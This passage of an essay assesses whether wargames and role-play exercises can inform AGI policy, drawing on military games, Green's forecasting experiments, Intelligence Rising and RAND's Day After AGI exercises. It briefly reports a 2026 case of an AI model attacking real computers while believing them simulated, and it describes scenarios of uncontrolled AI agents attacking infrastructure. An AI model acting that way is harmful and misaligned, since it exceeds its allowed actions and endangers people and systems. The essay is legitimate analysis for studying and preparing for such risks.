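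Millennium Challenge 2002 is harder to score. The US military spent about $250 million on it and combined computer simulation with exercises by real troops, so only part of it was strictly a wargame. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf. He sent his orders by motorcycle so the Americans could not intercept them, and attacked their fleet with cruise missiles and small boats. In the simulation he sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do, and the American side won. Van Riper gave up his command in protest.

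The organisers had a practical defence against the usual charge that the game was rigged. They had thousands of real troops in the field, and stopping when the fleet sank would have wasted most of the exercise. The United States invaded Iraq the following year without losing a ship, but Iraq had nothing like Van Riper's fleet, so the invasion is weak evidence about whether his attack would have worked.

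All four games are famous because of what happened next or because someone involved complained publicly, so they are a poor sample. Between the world wars, Naval War College students also played out wars with Britain, but few people mention those games now because that war never came. To estimate how often military games are right, a researcher would need a list of games compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, with the forecast from each.

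### The state of the Pentagon's records

The Pentagon, which plays more wargames than almost anyone, does not have such a list. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the Pentagon's analytic games in *Defense Analysis* (2023). It found that military organisations kept their data in separate systems with no regular way of sharing it, and that some results went unrecorded. A central repository had existed since 2015, but only sponsors whose games were paid for by a special Pentagon fund had to contribute to it. Several officials who worked on wargames had never heard of it, and others thought it had closed.

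The quality of the games also varied. None of the services had standard training or qualifications for wargamers, and several organisations struggled to find people who could play an adversary convincingly. One research centre running a game did not know enough about certain underwater capabilities to rule on the players' moves. Officials told GAO that any game can be biased towards a conclusion its sponsor wants. One military command suspected that an aerospace contractor was using a game to promote systems it sold.

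The officials whom the auditors interviewed described a game as one part of a longer programme of research, alongside exercises and computer models. They did not claim that their games could predict wars, and they said that nobody should base a major decision on a single game. The Pentagon accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations. GAO now lists the three on training in the Navy, Air Force and Space Force as complete. The recommendations on sharing data are still open.

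These findings are mostly about how the Pentagon manages its games, and a badly managed game can still be accurate. But its accuracy is hard to check without good records. Five years into the Pentagon's drive to revive wargaming, a practitioner wrote in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that "we still don't know if the department's wargames are working".

### Experiments with role-play as a forecasting method

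Outside the military, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, have directly tested whether role-play can forecast real decisions. In their experiments, people read a description of a real conflict, usually without knowing which one it was. Some gave their opinion of what the parties would decide. Others acted out the dispute in the roles of the people involved, and the researchers counted the decision they reached as their forecast. Green calls this method simulated interaction.

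Green published his first results in 2002. *Role Play Works* gives the figures for the five conflicts in which the parties interacted directly or indirectly. Participants chose the most likely decision from a list. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, were right 28 percent of the time, and university students using only their own judgement were right 27 percent. Students who acted out the conflicts did much better.

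Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, extended the work to eight conflicts. Twenty-three game theorists made 102 forecasts and got 31 percent right. Students made 357 forecasts without any method and got 32 percent right. Of 105 forecasts from simulated interaction, 62 percent were right. A random choice from three options would be right a third of the time, so the game theorists' expertise seems to have helped them very little.

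Later work gave similar figures. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones were right 45 percent of the time, better than unaided judgement but worse than simulated interaction. Expertise did not appear to affect accuracy, although the experts had expected it to. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) reported that groups of novices who acted out nine conflicts were right 60 percent of the time. The interaction seems to be essential, since both experts and novices forecast badly when Green and his co-authors only asked them to imagine themselves in the other person's position, as Avin and colleagues note in their case for AI role-play.

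This is better evidence than anything in the military record, because the researchers compared methods on the same cases and counted the failures. But the 105 role-play forecasts cover only eight conflicts, about 13 each. Repeating a conflict shows how consistently groups reach the same decision, but tells us little about how well the method would work on other conflicts. Someone writing a briefing about a finished dispute may also reveal the outcome by including the details that turned out to be important. And Green tested game theorists' forecasts, which is not quite a test of game theory itself.

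Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, reviewed the first experiment and found some biases in its design. He thought they favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-play was probably larger than the 44 percent reduction in errors that Green had measured. But Armstrong had an interest in the method and later worked with Green, so his review was not independent.

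There is reason to doubt that this success rate would carry over to AI. Green's conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a company takeover and a quarrel between countries over water. A student who has never managed a hospital can still guess what a hospital manager wants and how far she will go to avoid a strike. Avin and colleagues found that most of their players had some idea of what an American president cares about or can do, but that this was not true of technology executives or heads of AI laboratories. A good facilitator can provide some of the missing knowledge, but the players then depend more on the facilitator's view of the world.

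Players will probably be worst at playing an AI system. People can play a union leader because they share most of a union leader's motives, but they can't rely on shared motives to play an AI. In 2026, one of Anthropic's models kept attacking real computers while reasoning that they were simulated. A person playing that model would probably have stopped once there was strong evidence that the computers were real, or continued for a human reason such as ambition or spite.

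Green's participants also had an easier task than players in an AI strategy game would. They forecast a single decision, usually by choosing from a list of options they were given. In a game about AGI, players have no such list, and an early mistake affects every later turn. The outcome also depends on technical facts that players can't discover by negotiating with each other, such as how quickly AI research speeds up.

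Armstrong's advice on when to use role-play is more encouraging for AI games. As Avin and colleagues summarise it, role-play suits situations with conflict between the decision-makers and large changes ahead, where forecasters cannot simply extend past trends. That describes AI well, which is a reason to try role-play but does not show that its forecasts would be right 60 percent of the time. The experiments are most relevant to AI games that resemble Green's cases. For example, players might forecast whether a company will comply, sue or negotiate when a regulator orders it to withdraw a model after an accident, which is a fairly ordinary dispute between familiar kinds of organisation.

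### How far the contrast with AI games holds

Only some military wargames are well grounded. Games about single engagements largely are, though the numbers in them can be badly wrong. Campaign games are grounded in parts, but the CSIS team's treatment of cyberattacks suggests that even careful designers guess when they come to a new technology. Crisis games are mostly ungrounded, yet governments have played them at the highest level for more than sixty years.

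An AI strategy game is much closer to a nuclear crisis game than to a game about a missile duel. In both AI and nuclear crisis games, a few leaders make decisions about a very powerful technology, and nobody has seen the worst outcome. The criticism that AI games are speculative is therefore weaker when the comparison is with nuclear crisis games than when it is with convoy games.

Nuclear game designers, though, at least knew what the weapons would do physically. They had records of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and hundreds of test explosions, and could look up how far from a blast of a given size a brick house would collapse. Their knowledge had gaps. The best-known study of nuclear winter, for example, was published only in December 1983, six months after Proud Prophet. But the designer of a game about AGI has to decide before the first turn whether the AI will get more powerful every few months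 and whether it will follow orders, which Schelling never had to decide about the bombs in the Berlin crisis.

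## Benefits that do not depend on prediction

Blough conceded that a game about AGI would predict nothing. In the thread under *Wargaming AGI Development*, he wrote that he mostly wanted deep conversations about AGI to become faster and more transparent. A game could help by giving people concrete situations to discuss, showing several factors at work at once, and leaving the players with a shared set of events to argue about.

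An officer who plays a military game about convoys can learn from a model that others have already worked out. Players in a game about AGI each bring their own model, which may be vague, and the game gives them situations to compare it with.

A wargame can help players find assumptions they have never examined, even though its invented events are not evidence of what real companies do. Suppose that, in the game with two governments and two companies, the first company discovers that spies have copied its new system and hides the theft from its government because it fears an inspection. A player who has always assumed that a company would report such a theft at once now has to explain why the company's silence is unrealistic, or change his mind.

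*Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can do better"?* (Ellison and Shepherd, 2025) makes a similar case for wargames of every kind. Ellison and Shepherd describe a wargame as an immersive thought experiment and consider its insights valid if the players' decisions faithfully reflect how they think the situation works, whether or not those decisions succeed. They acknowledge the difficulty that players can make the same decision for different reasons. The organisers would have to ask players for their reasons, because two players might both reject a treaty, one because she expects the other side to cheat and the other because he thinks AGI is fifty years away.

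Blough had also noticed that people writing about AGI usually discuss one dimension at a time, for the sake of clarity. They might debate how fast AI will improve without considering how secretive the companies will become. In a game, these dimensions affect each other. A company improving its systems quickly has more to lose from spies, so it may publish less, and a government that learns less from the company may regulate it more harshly. Blough admitted that a game would show such interactions only at "extremely low-resolution", but he knew of no other way to study them.

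The shared events matter because they are common knowledge, meaning that every player knows what happened and knows that the others know it. Blough thought the MIRI Conversations had shown how hard this is to achieve. Two people can argue at length about whether an AI accident would alarm governments while imagining very different accidents. If they have just played through one together, they can discuss the same accident, even if they still disagree.

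Blough first thought that the interactions between factors might be a game's biggest benefit. He understood another commenter to be arguing that a game was more likely to add to the list of things that might matter, and asked why. He ended up mostly agreeing with that view, because nobody can study an interaction without knowing what is interacting. He suggested using plausible interactions, meaning only ones that seemed as if they could happen in real life, as a "detection mechanism" for factors that people had missed. Once the list was good enough, people could divide the problem into parts and study those.

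A longer list of possibilities is easier to defend as a benefit of wargaming than the interactions players see in a game, because an interaction, such as a trade-off between speed and safety, may come straight from the rules. A new item on the list only has to be possible, and players can judge that after the game without trusting the rules.

### What a planner would not think of

Thomas Schelling, who ran the Berlin games of 1961, defended crisis games for decades. A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a post on a blog about serious games, describes drafts on the method's strengths and weaknesses that Schelling, Robert Levine and William Jones circulated inside RAND in 1964. Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant. According to the post, crisis games appealed to civilian strategists at the time because they believed the nuclear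 standoff was so new that earlier military confrontations were a poor guide to it. The LessWrong commenter cited much the same ignorance about AI as a reason not to play.

Schelling's best-known argument for games is that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot write down "a list of the things that would never occur to him". It comes from a 1987 essay that the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length. The essay also lists some ordinary advantages. People memorise the streets of Berlin faster in a game than by poring over a map. They can try out a policy that they would not yet want to propose seriously, and someone playing a Russian leader can mock his own government without getting into trouble. Schelling concedes that these other advantages give no reason, in principle, why ordinary analysis could not produce the same insights.

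Schelling's point is true by definition, since an item has occurred to a person as soon as he writes it down. It shows that a planner needs somebody else, but that could just as well be a colleague who reviews the plan as an opponent in a game. Conversable Economist treats the remark as a defence of economic models, because a simple model of supply and demand makes its user consider reasons for a price change that he would otherwise have missed. Schelling's argument cannot settle the empirical question of whether games turn up more surprises, or better ones, than these other methods.

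The players may also share a blind spot. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, warn against what they call the "sanitary fantasy", in which nothing goes embarrassingly wrong and nobody misbehaves. The designer of a game about the Iraq war would have thought of insurgents, allies and power cuts, but would probably not have included American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a scandal that badly damaged the United States' reputation in the Arab world. Perla and McGrady think even an expert opposing team might miss something like this, because its members have a worldview of their own. In an AI game, players who all work for an AI company could have the same trouble imagining misconduct by its staff.

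Sometimes a player raises an important possibility and the organisers ignore it. During the Japanese navy's game before Midway, according to Rubel, somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the attack on the island. The planners seem to have dropped the question. Their plan relied on surprise, and they had no time to write another. Rubel thinks they should at least have searched the sea northeast of Midway more widely.

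That question was valuable even though the dice had exaggerated what the bombers from Midway could do. An officer only had to see that an ambush was possible to ask about it. But historians remember the question because the ambush happened. The officers could have asked about twenty other dangers that never arose, and they did not have enough search aircraft to guard against them all.

### What kind of knowledge a game gives

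Rubel borrows a scale from John Hanley, another wargaming researcher, that sorts problems by what people do not know about them. In some problems, people know the odds, as when a navy estimates the chance that a submarine is in a certain patch of sea. In others, they know the situation, but the result depends on what two or more opponents choose. Structural indeterminacy is at the far end of the scale, where people understand important parts of the problem too poorly to state it in terms of odds or opponents' choices. Hanley considered wargames a loosely structured tool that suits such loosely structured problems.

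AGI is clearly one of them, since designers of AI games are not sure what the variables are. In Hanley's view, this makes a game more suitable than a calculation. But the knowledge people gain from a game is correspondingly weak. Rubel calls it "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and to some potential causes and effects. Somebody then has to judge whether these apply to the real world.

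Some findings are firmer than that. In one homeland security exercise, officials from a state emergency agency learned that they had to request federal help formally after a disaster rather than expect it to arrive. This American procedure would have applied equally if the organisers had chosen a flood or an earthquake. Another game showed that none of the military services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. Rubel regards this as usable intelligence too, though the finding must have depended partly on how strong the designers had made those defences.

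Rubel also points out that parts of a game can be real. If players have to pass orders through an actual chain of command, they are really communicating, even though the war is imaginary. An AI game could do the same. If a company's security staff discovered a simulated theft at night and could not reach by phone the officials who would handle a real one, the organisers would have found a real fault, even if the theft scenario was far-fetched.

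Rubel is much more sceptical of counting how often something happens across games. One large military organisation built a system that gave a result more weight the more games it appeared in. The system mostly recorded senior experts' comments, and because organisers tended to invite the same people each time, one person's opinion could be counted repeatedly. Rubel prefers to piece together what different games suggest about a problem, such as a flawed command arrangement in one and a shortage of weapons in another.

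Edward Parson, who studied environmental policy at Harvard, reached similar conclusions from a different field. A Horse of Peas' *Parson* (2007) summarises his 1996 chapter on what people can learn from a game. Parson thought that complex games were poor experiments because organisers cannot repeat them under controlled conditions. He thought most of their value so far had come from encouraging creativity and fresh insights. He also saw promise in using them to combine the technical side of a problem with its politics and economics, which few people had tried.

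Parson had doubts about using a game to teach decision-makers the essentials of a complex problem. The designers of such a game must build in insights that are "true, important, relatively enduring" and that the players lack. This is a serious problem for AI games, since a minister may leave believing she has learned how AI races work when she has learned how one designer thinks they work. Parson's safeguard was a critical debrief in which players could challenge the game's design as equals of its designers.

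*How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (Parson, 1996), a paper on climate change, lists eight kinds of knowledge that policymakers may need, only one of which is the probability of an event. Before estimating probabilities, policymakers have to work out what kind of issue they face and which actors, causes and responses are relevant, or they risk "giving precise answers to the wrong questions". They also face uncertainty about how other people will respond to a decision, which Parson called strategic uncertainty. For example, the effects of an American carbon tax depend on how OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, responds. Parson recommended games and similar exercises as a supplement to computer models and expert panels.

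### Practice for a crisis

RAND runs games about AGI because it thinks governments will probably have to improvise. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that the effects of AGI could be very large, but nobody can say what form they will take. They therefore think the American government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, and will more likely develop policy in response to crises and incidents.

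A government can still prepare for such crises. RAND's Day After AGI exercises are meant to show which questions players struggle to answer in a crisis, which capabilities they wish they had, and which playbooks they need. In one scenario, players respond to a huge cyberattack that turns out to be the work of AI agents outside anyone's control. Players concluded that the United States had no adequate plan for such an attack.

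This argument still relies on a forecast that AI policy will follow crises, but it does not depend on which crisis comes first. The exercises would matter less if Congress passed a detailed AGI law well before anyone built AGI, though officials would still need to know how to carry out the law in an emergency.

Perla and McGrady argue that a game can prepare leaders for a crisis quite unlike the one they played, because it gives them some practice at handling pressure and responsibility. They call what players gain "synthetic experience". Unlike the reader of a story, a player has to make a decision, defend it to other people and live with the result for the rest of the game.

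Their evidence is mixed. They cite the US Navy's games between the world wars as a success, and a July 2004 Federal Emergency Management Agency game about a hurricane flooding New Orleans as a failure. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city the next year, and the agency still responded badly. The game's scenario was very accurate, but that was not enough to prepare the agency.

Perla and McGrady also cite an experiment in which some students read a suspenseful account of how George Washington became president. They then took longer than other students to confirm that he had been the first president, as if the story had briefly made them doubt it. Perla and McGrady admit that this "doesn't prove much". The students were also reading a story rather than playing a game.

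According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), two divisions at RAND built rival Cold War games in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their game, while the social scientists held back in theirs. The article attributes much of the difference to the realism and emotion of the social scientists' game. That explanation fits the idea of synthetic experience, but the two games also had different players, and social scientists might have been more cautious in any game.

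### If the scenario never happens

In 1962, RAND played another game, called SAFE, six times, with one side planning American forces for the next decade and the other planning Soviet ones. Brown and Paxson (1975), in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, compared those plans with what the two countries built. The main causes of the differences included changes of policy and new technology that nobody had foreseen. But RAND had played SAFE for orientation, not as a forecast, so the comparison cannot show whether the players became better at planning forces.

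The scenario in an AI game will probably not come true. Suppose a ministry plays a game in which uncontrolled AI agents shut down the power grid in 2029, and by 2040 nothing of the kind has happened. Some of what the ministry learned would still be useful.

| What the players gained | If the scenario never happens | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| They learned that no plan exists | They keep it | Whether anyone present would have known of a plan |
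| They found a fault in a real procedure | They keep it, and it may help in other emergencies | Whether they used the real procedure in the game |
| They added a factor to the list | They keep it if it could matter in other scenarios | Their judgement of what is possible |
| They found a hidden assumption or disagreement | They keep it | A careful debrief |
| They saw how several factors interact | They keep part of it | How much of the interaction came from the rules |
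| They practised deciding under pressure | They keep it if a later crisis makes similar demands | Whether the practice carries over, for which the evidence is thin |
| They ranked plans by urgency | They may have ranked them wrongly | Probabilities from outside the game |

Discovering that a government lacks a plan is the clearest example of a benefit that does not depend on prediction. If a government has no plan for shutting down AI agents that have spread across its networks, that gap already exists when the game is played, and players can discover it with any scenario in which they would need the plan. They could be wrong, because an agency that sent nobody to the game may have one, but the organisers can check by asking.

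Deciding what to do about the gap is harder, because it depends partly on how likely the disaster is. Suppose the government has no plan for uncontrolled AI agents and none for the theft of an advanced AI system, and can prepare for only one of them. Uncontrolled agents would do $2 trillion of damage, a theft would do $200 billion, and a plan would halve the damage in either case. If the chance of a theft over the next decade is 20 percent, a plan for it saves $20 billion on average. A plan for uncontrolled agents saves $10 billion if the chance of that disaster is 1 percent, but $40 billion if it is 4 percent. The government should start with the theft if the chance of uncontrolled agents is below 2 percent and with the agents if it is above, but it cannot learn that chance from a wargame.

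Perla and McGrady want designers to pay less attention to the relative probability of events and more to their consequences. That makes sense for training people, since a leader needs practice with shock and confusion whatever the cause. But they also write that "probabilities affect budgets", so a government still has to consider how likely events are when it sets a budget.

Some preparations cost so little that a rough estimate of a disaster's probability is enough to justify them. A $1 million plan that would save $1 trillion in a disaster is worth writing if the chance of the disaster is greater than one in a million. A government could reasonably write several such plans after a few games, but those games would not justify rebuilding the control systems of its power grid, because it would have to give up other things to pay for that.

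### Cheaper methods and what opponents add

A sceptic could accept these benefits and still object that people can get them without a game, by writing a detailed scenario or interviewing experts. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed a method called scenario scrutiny. People who recommend an AI policy would describe in detail a future in which somebody adopts it, then check whether the policy still looks sensible.

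Replacing a short exercise with interviews saves less than it sounds. RAND's short exercises last two hours and have ten to sixteen participants, who do not need to prepare, so each takes 20 to 32 hours of their time in total. Interviewing the same people for an hour each would take 10 to 16 hours. A game also needs a facilitator and notetakers, but somebody has to decide what to ask in either case. In 1964, RAND judged the cost of its crisis games moderate compared with other research techniques. Interviews would save more if the game lasted several days or needed a minister's time.

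If a researcher already suspects that a plan is missing, an interview is clearly better than a wargame, because she can phone the agency and ask. A written scenario can also do much of what Blough wanted, since it is concrete, lets several factors interact, and gives all its readers the same events to consider. Even the request that inspired him was for a story. An author can spend weeks removing contradictions from a scenario, while a wargame's facilitator has to rule on a surprising move in a minute or two.

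Stories can also move leaders. Perla and McGrady describe how President Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about biological terrorism, and was so alarmed that he had intelligence experts assess its credibility. The White House held a wargame on the subject in March 1998. After a cabinet meeting that April, Clinton asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. Two reporters who investigated the episode wrote that the novel had affected him more than official sources had. It may also have influenced him more than the wargame did, though he could not have learned from either how likely an attack was.

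A person writing a scenario alone has no opponent to challenge it. Someone who favours an inspection treaty can write that the rival country lets the inspectors in, and may never notice that this is a convenient assumption. In a game, another person plays the rival and may look for a building that the treaty doesn't cover. Authors also tend to know what outcome they are writing towards. According to A Horse of Peas (2007), H. A. DeWeerd, who worked on scenarios at RAND, observed that writers often start from the crisis they want and fill in the background afterwards.

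A scenario's author also knows what every character means, so it is hard for the author to be surprised when one character misreads another. Schelling thought games were useful for this problem. His example was the 1962 blockade of Cuba, which he considered President Kennedy's best way of conveying American intentions to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. "He has to see you move," Kennedy said of Khrushchev. A player who orders a similar show of resolve finds out how it looks to someone who doesn't know her intentions. In an AI game, if one government moves its best researchers to a military base to protect them from spies, another may conclude that it is building a weapon.

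The best evidence for the value of opponents comes from Green's experiments, in which acting out a conflict produced much better predictions than imagining it. The result also suggests that people notice things when they deal with each other that they miss when they think alone. Avin and colleagues add that conflict between players pushes them to come up with creative moves.

Players in an AI game need some reasons to cooperate and some reasons to cheat. Ellison and Shepherd want opponents with incompatible goals, because players then try as hard as they can to win. But rival governments and companies would all lose from an AI disaster, so a game that only one side can win would exaggerate their hostility.

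Some exercises have no opponents. In RAND's cyberattack scenario, the players disagree with each other, but they all play senior officials in the same government, and the organisers have written the attack and its second stage in advance. Rubel would not call an event a wargame if its only data were what the participants said. RAND's exercises come close to that, and a group interview about a written scenario might produce many of the same findings. That may be enough for RAND, since people can notice that they lack a plan without an opponent.

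A treaty is different because its success depends on what the other side does. According to Avin and colleagues, Parson thought role-play was appropriate when the outcome depends on the decisions of several parties, their options are unclear, and many large organisations may have to work together. An AI treaty meets all three conditions. Its supporters could start with little effort by writing a scenario in which governments sign it, then giving the draft to one person whose only job is to find a way to cheat without getting caught. If that person finds one in an afternoon, the supporters can fix the treaty before they invite sixteen people to play.

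## What AI strategy games have produced so far

People have now played AI strategy games hundreds of times. The organisers have published patterns of play that resemble forecasts, long lists of plans and powers that governments lack, and impressions of how players' views changed. The lists are the most useful because they are the easiest to check. The patterns depend heavily on the games' rules, and most claims about changed views come from the people who ran the games.

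### Patterns in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising usually has four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power, which roughly represent its influence, armed forces and hacking skill. The facilitator uses these scores to decide whether a team's policy actions succeed.

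Players unlock inventions by climbing a technology tree. The version Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe has two branches, one for AI that understands language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New products also cause problems such as disinformation, and these lower a global stability score unless a team uses an action to deal with them. In one example, the score starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

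A team can hide its research or policy actions from the others, and the facilitator then resolves them privately. A company can therefore sign a treaty against a line of research and continue it in secret. When the teams agree on an AI treaty, the facilitator may ask each of them privately whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder if the players have put a lot of effort into verification.

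Avin, Gruetzemacher and a third designer, James Fox, facilitated 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. Five games took place at conferences and had 20 to 60 people each, while most of the others had 8 to 12. The groups included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university classes.

Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events. It often mattered most near the end of a game, when one side led in AI research and the other in cyber power. At that point, one turn could erase an advantage that a team had spent the whole game building.

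In the games, companies almost always raced each other when their research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it in their own research until the last moment. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to wait, and no team delayed because of safety concerns. Some players agreed to pause before anyone had such a system, and those games tended to end better.

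The teams usually formed blocs along national lines. The players for China and a Chinese company often spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. American companies bargained harder with their government than Chinese companies did, and deceived it more often. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In about a third of the most recent games, computer chips were the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan. Losing Taiwan's chips slowed American companies but did not stop them.

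Cooperation mostly happened when a government nationalised a company or drew it into a partnership. Teams agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team broke the agreement.

Several teams often reached the top of the tree on the last turn. Each then rolled to find out whether its system was safe, and the story ended badly if any system was unsafe. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, all of them would be safe 64 percent of the time with two teams and 51 percent of the time with three. Under these rules, a close race makes a bad ending more likely even if no company cuts corners on safety.

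The designers put some of these patterns into the game, so not all of them can be treated as forecasts. They deliberately made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, which helps explain why governments usually lagged behind. The facilitators observed that the American government was often preoccupied with elections, but the rules made it face one every two turns, decided partly by dice. The Chinese teams' sitting together is more informative, because no rule required it. But it is evidence of how mostly Western players imagine China, which may not be how China behaves.

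The records are also thin. The organisers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, but only 17 of the 43 games have one. For the study, each facilitator reread his own forms and wrote down what he thought the games had taught him. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, then led a session in which the three grouped their answers. This produced twelve clusters of patterns but very few numbers, so readers cannot tell whether "quite a few games" means six or twenty. The forms included a ranking of eleven themes, such as military threats and espionage, so it should be possible to publish better figures for at least those 17 games.

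Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems, including that the same three people designed the game, ran it and wrote about it. The patterns they report are best read as hypotheses. For example, another team could test whether players still refuse to delay deployment when the rules increase the reward for waiting.

### What players found missing

RAND's two-hour Day After AGI exercises are much simpler. The 10 to 16 players advise the president on national security, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis, usually set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. In the second turn, they get news that normally makes the crisis worse.

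RAND's Rich Girven wrote in autumn 2025 that the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, using more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That is about 13 players per run. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total has since reached the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI, in which American intelligence learns that China is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. The players had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. Many recommended more capital investment in AI and looser energy regulations.

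The players' advice on China depended on what worried them most. Those who feared falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those more afraid of the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Their advice also depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. The exercise could not settle who was right, but it identified a disagreement worth trying to resolve before a real president has to choose.

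The Robot Insurgency scenario, the one about uncontrolled AI agents, starts after attacks on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems have killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Smith and colleagues describe four runs, held over two months from spring 2025. In every run, players struggled to choose a response because they did not know who was behind the attacks.

If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to stop China from exploiting the confusion around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in a coalition against them. If AI agents were acting on their own, the players needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

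The players then looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted several things that they thought the government lacked:

- a quick way to analyse an AI system and trace an attack to whoever had built or launched it
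- the ability to shut down particular vulnerable machines without shutting down everything, which would require help from the companies that make them
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care
- a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up before a crisis
- a way to counterattack, with suggestions ranging from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons

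Players sometimes disagreed about what a plan should contain. In the two runs that dealt with public messaging, some players wanted to encourage civilians to destroy robots that might be dangerous. Others pointed out that people might smash machines the country needed for its recovery.

Not all the players were well placed to know which plans already existed. About a third of the players across the four runs were current or former government officials, and most of those officials were in the last run. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in future runs some of the missing capabilities, such as a fast way to trace the attack. That would be a better test of whether they help than asking players what they want.

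RAND has since published results from other crises and other countries. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also debated whether restricting AI models was more useful than focusing on the people who might misuse them.

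RAND worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, to run exercises for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials play cabinet ministers. Their government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so any action against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

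In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, and anyone can download and run it. Ministers can no longer solve the problem by putting pressure on the company they funded.

The European players spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. They also had to trust the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. American players had a similar problem in Two Moonshots, when they could not check a company's claim to have reached AGI. A gap that appears in several countries and in different scenarios is more convincing than one that a single group mentions, although RAND helped design all these exercises and may have steered players towards it.

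RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines five tabletop exercises with interviews and a literature review. It concludes that companies, insurers, unions and charities could manage some AI risks that governments are unlikely to deal with in time. For example, large customers could refuse to buy AI from developers with poor safety practices.

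### Games in Congress and at AI companies

On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played a game about AI and cyberattacks. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027, in which China tries to delay American forces by disrupting transport. The members of Congress played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and past cyber operations played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the software that schedules cargo. To win a target, a side needed three more tokens on it than its opponent.

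The Americans spread their defences widely. The AI agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. It later attacked the software and data that shippers rely on, which the Americans had left exposed. It is not very surprising that an attacker will look for an undefended target, and the token rule rewards doing so. But the members of Congress had to decide what to leave undefended, which they could avoid in an ordinary briefing.

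Based on the game, CSIS recommended more money for local cyber defence and a lasting renewal of the law under which companies share information about threats. One of the bills it mentions was introduced in June, before the game took place, so the game cannot have given members the idea for it, though it may have made them more willing to support it.

AI companies are also rehearsing for crises, though much less is public about how they do it. According to the Futurism article *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026), leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic had worked through situations such as a massive cyberattack that their products made possible, or a political revolt after an AI catastrophe. Axios first reported the story in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026).

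OpenAI told Axios that it runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and that it does not consider those scenarios inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Wilkins compares the exercises to the Pentagon's wargames, but OpenAI's statement does not mention opposing teams or consequences for players' decisions, so they may be closer to planning meetings.

Exercises inside AI companies could still be very useful, because employees can test their real procedures, while outsiders playing an AI company have to guess at them. But the companies have a reason not to publish what they find, since a list of their weaknesses would interest attackers and regulators.

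### Giving the AI a player

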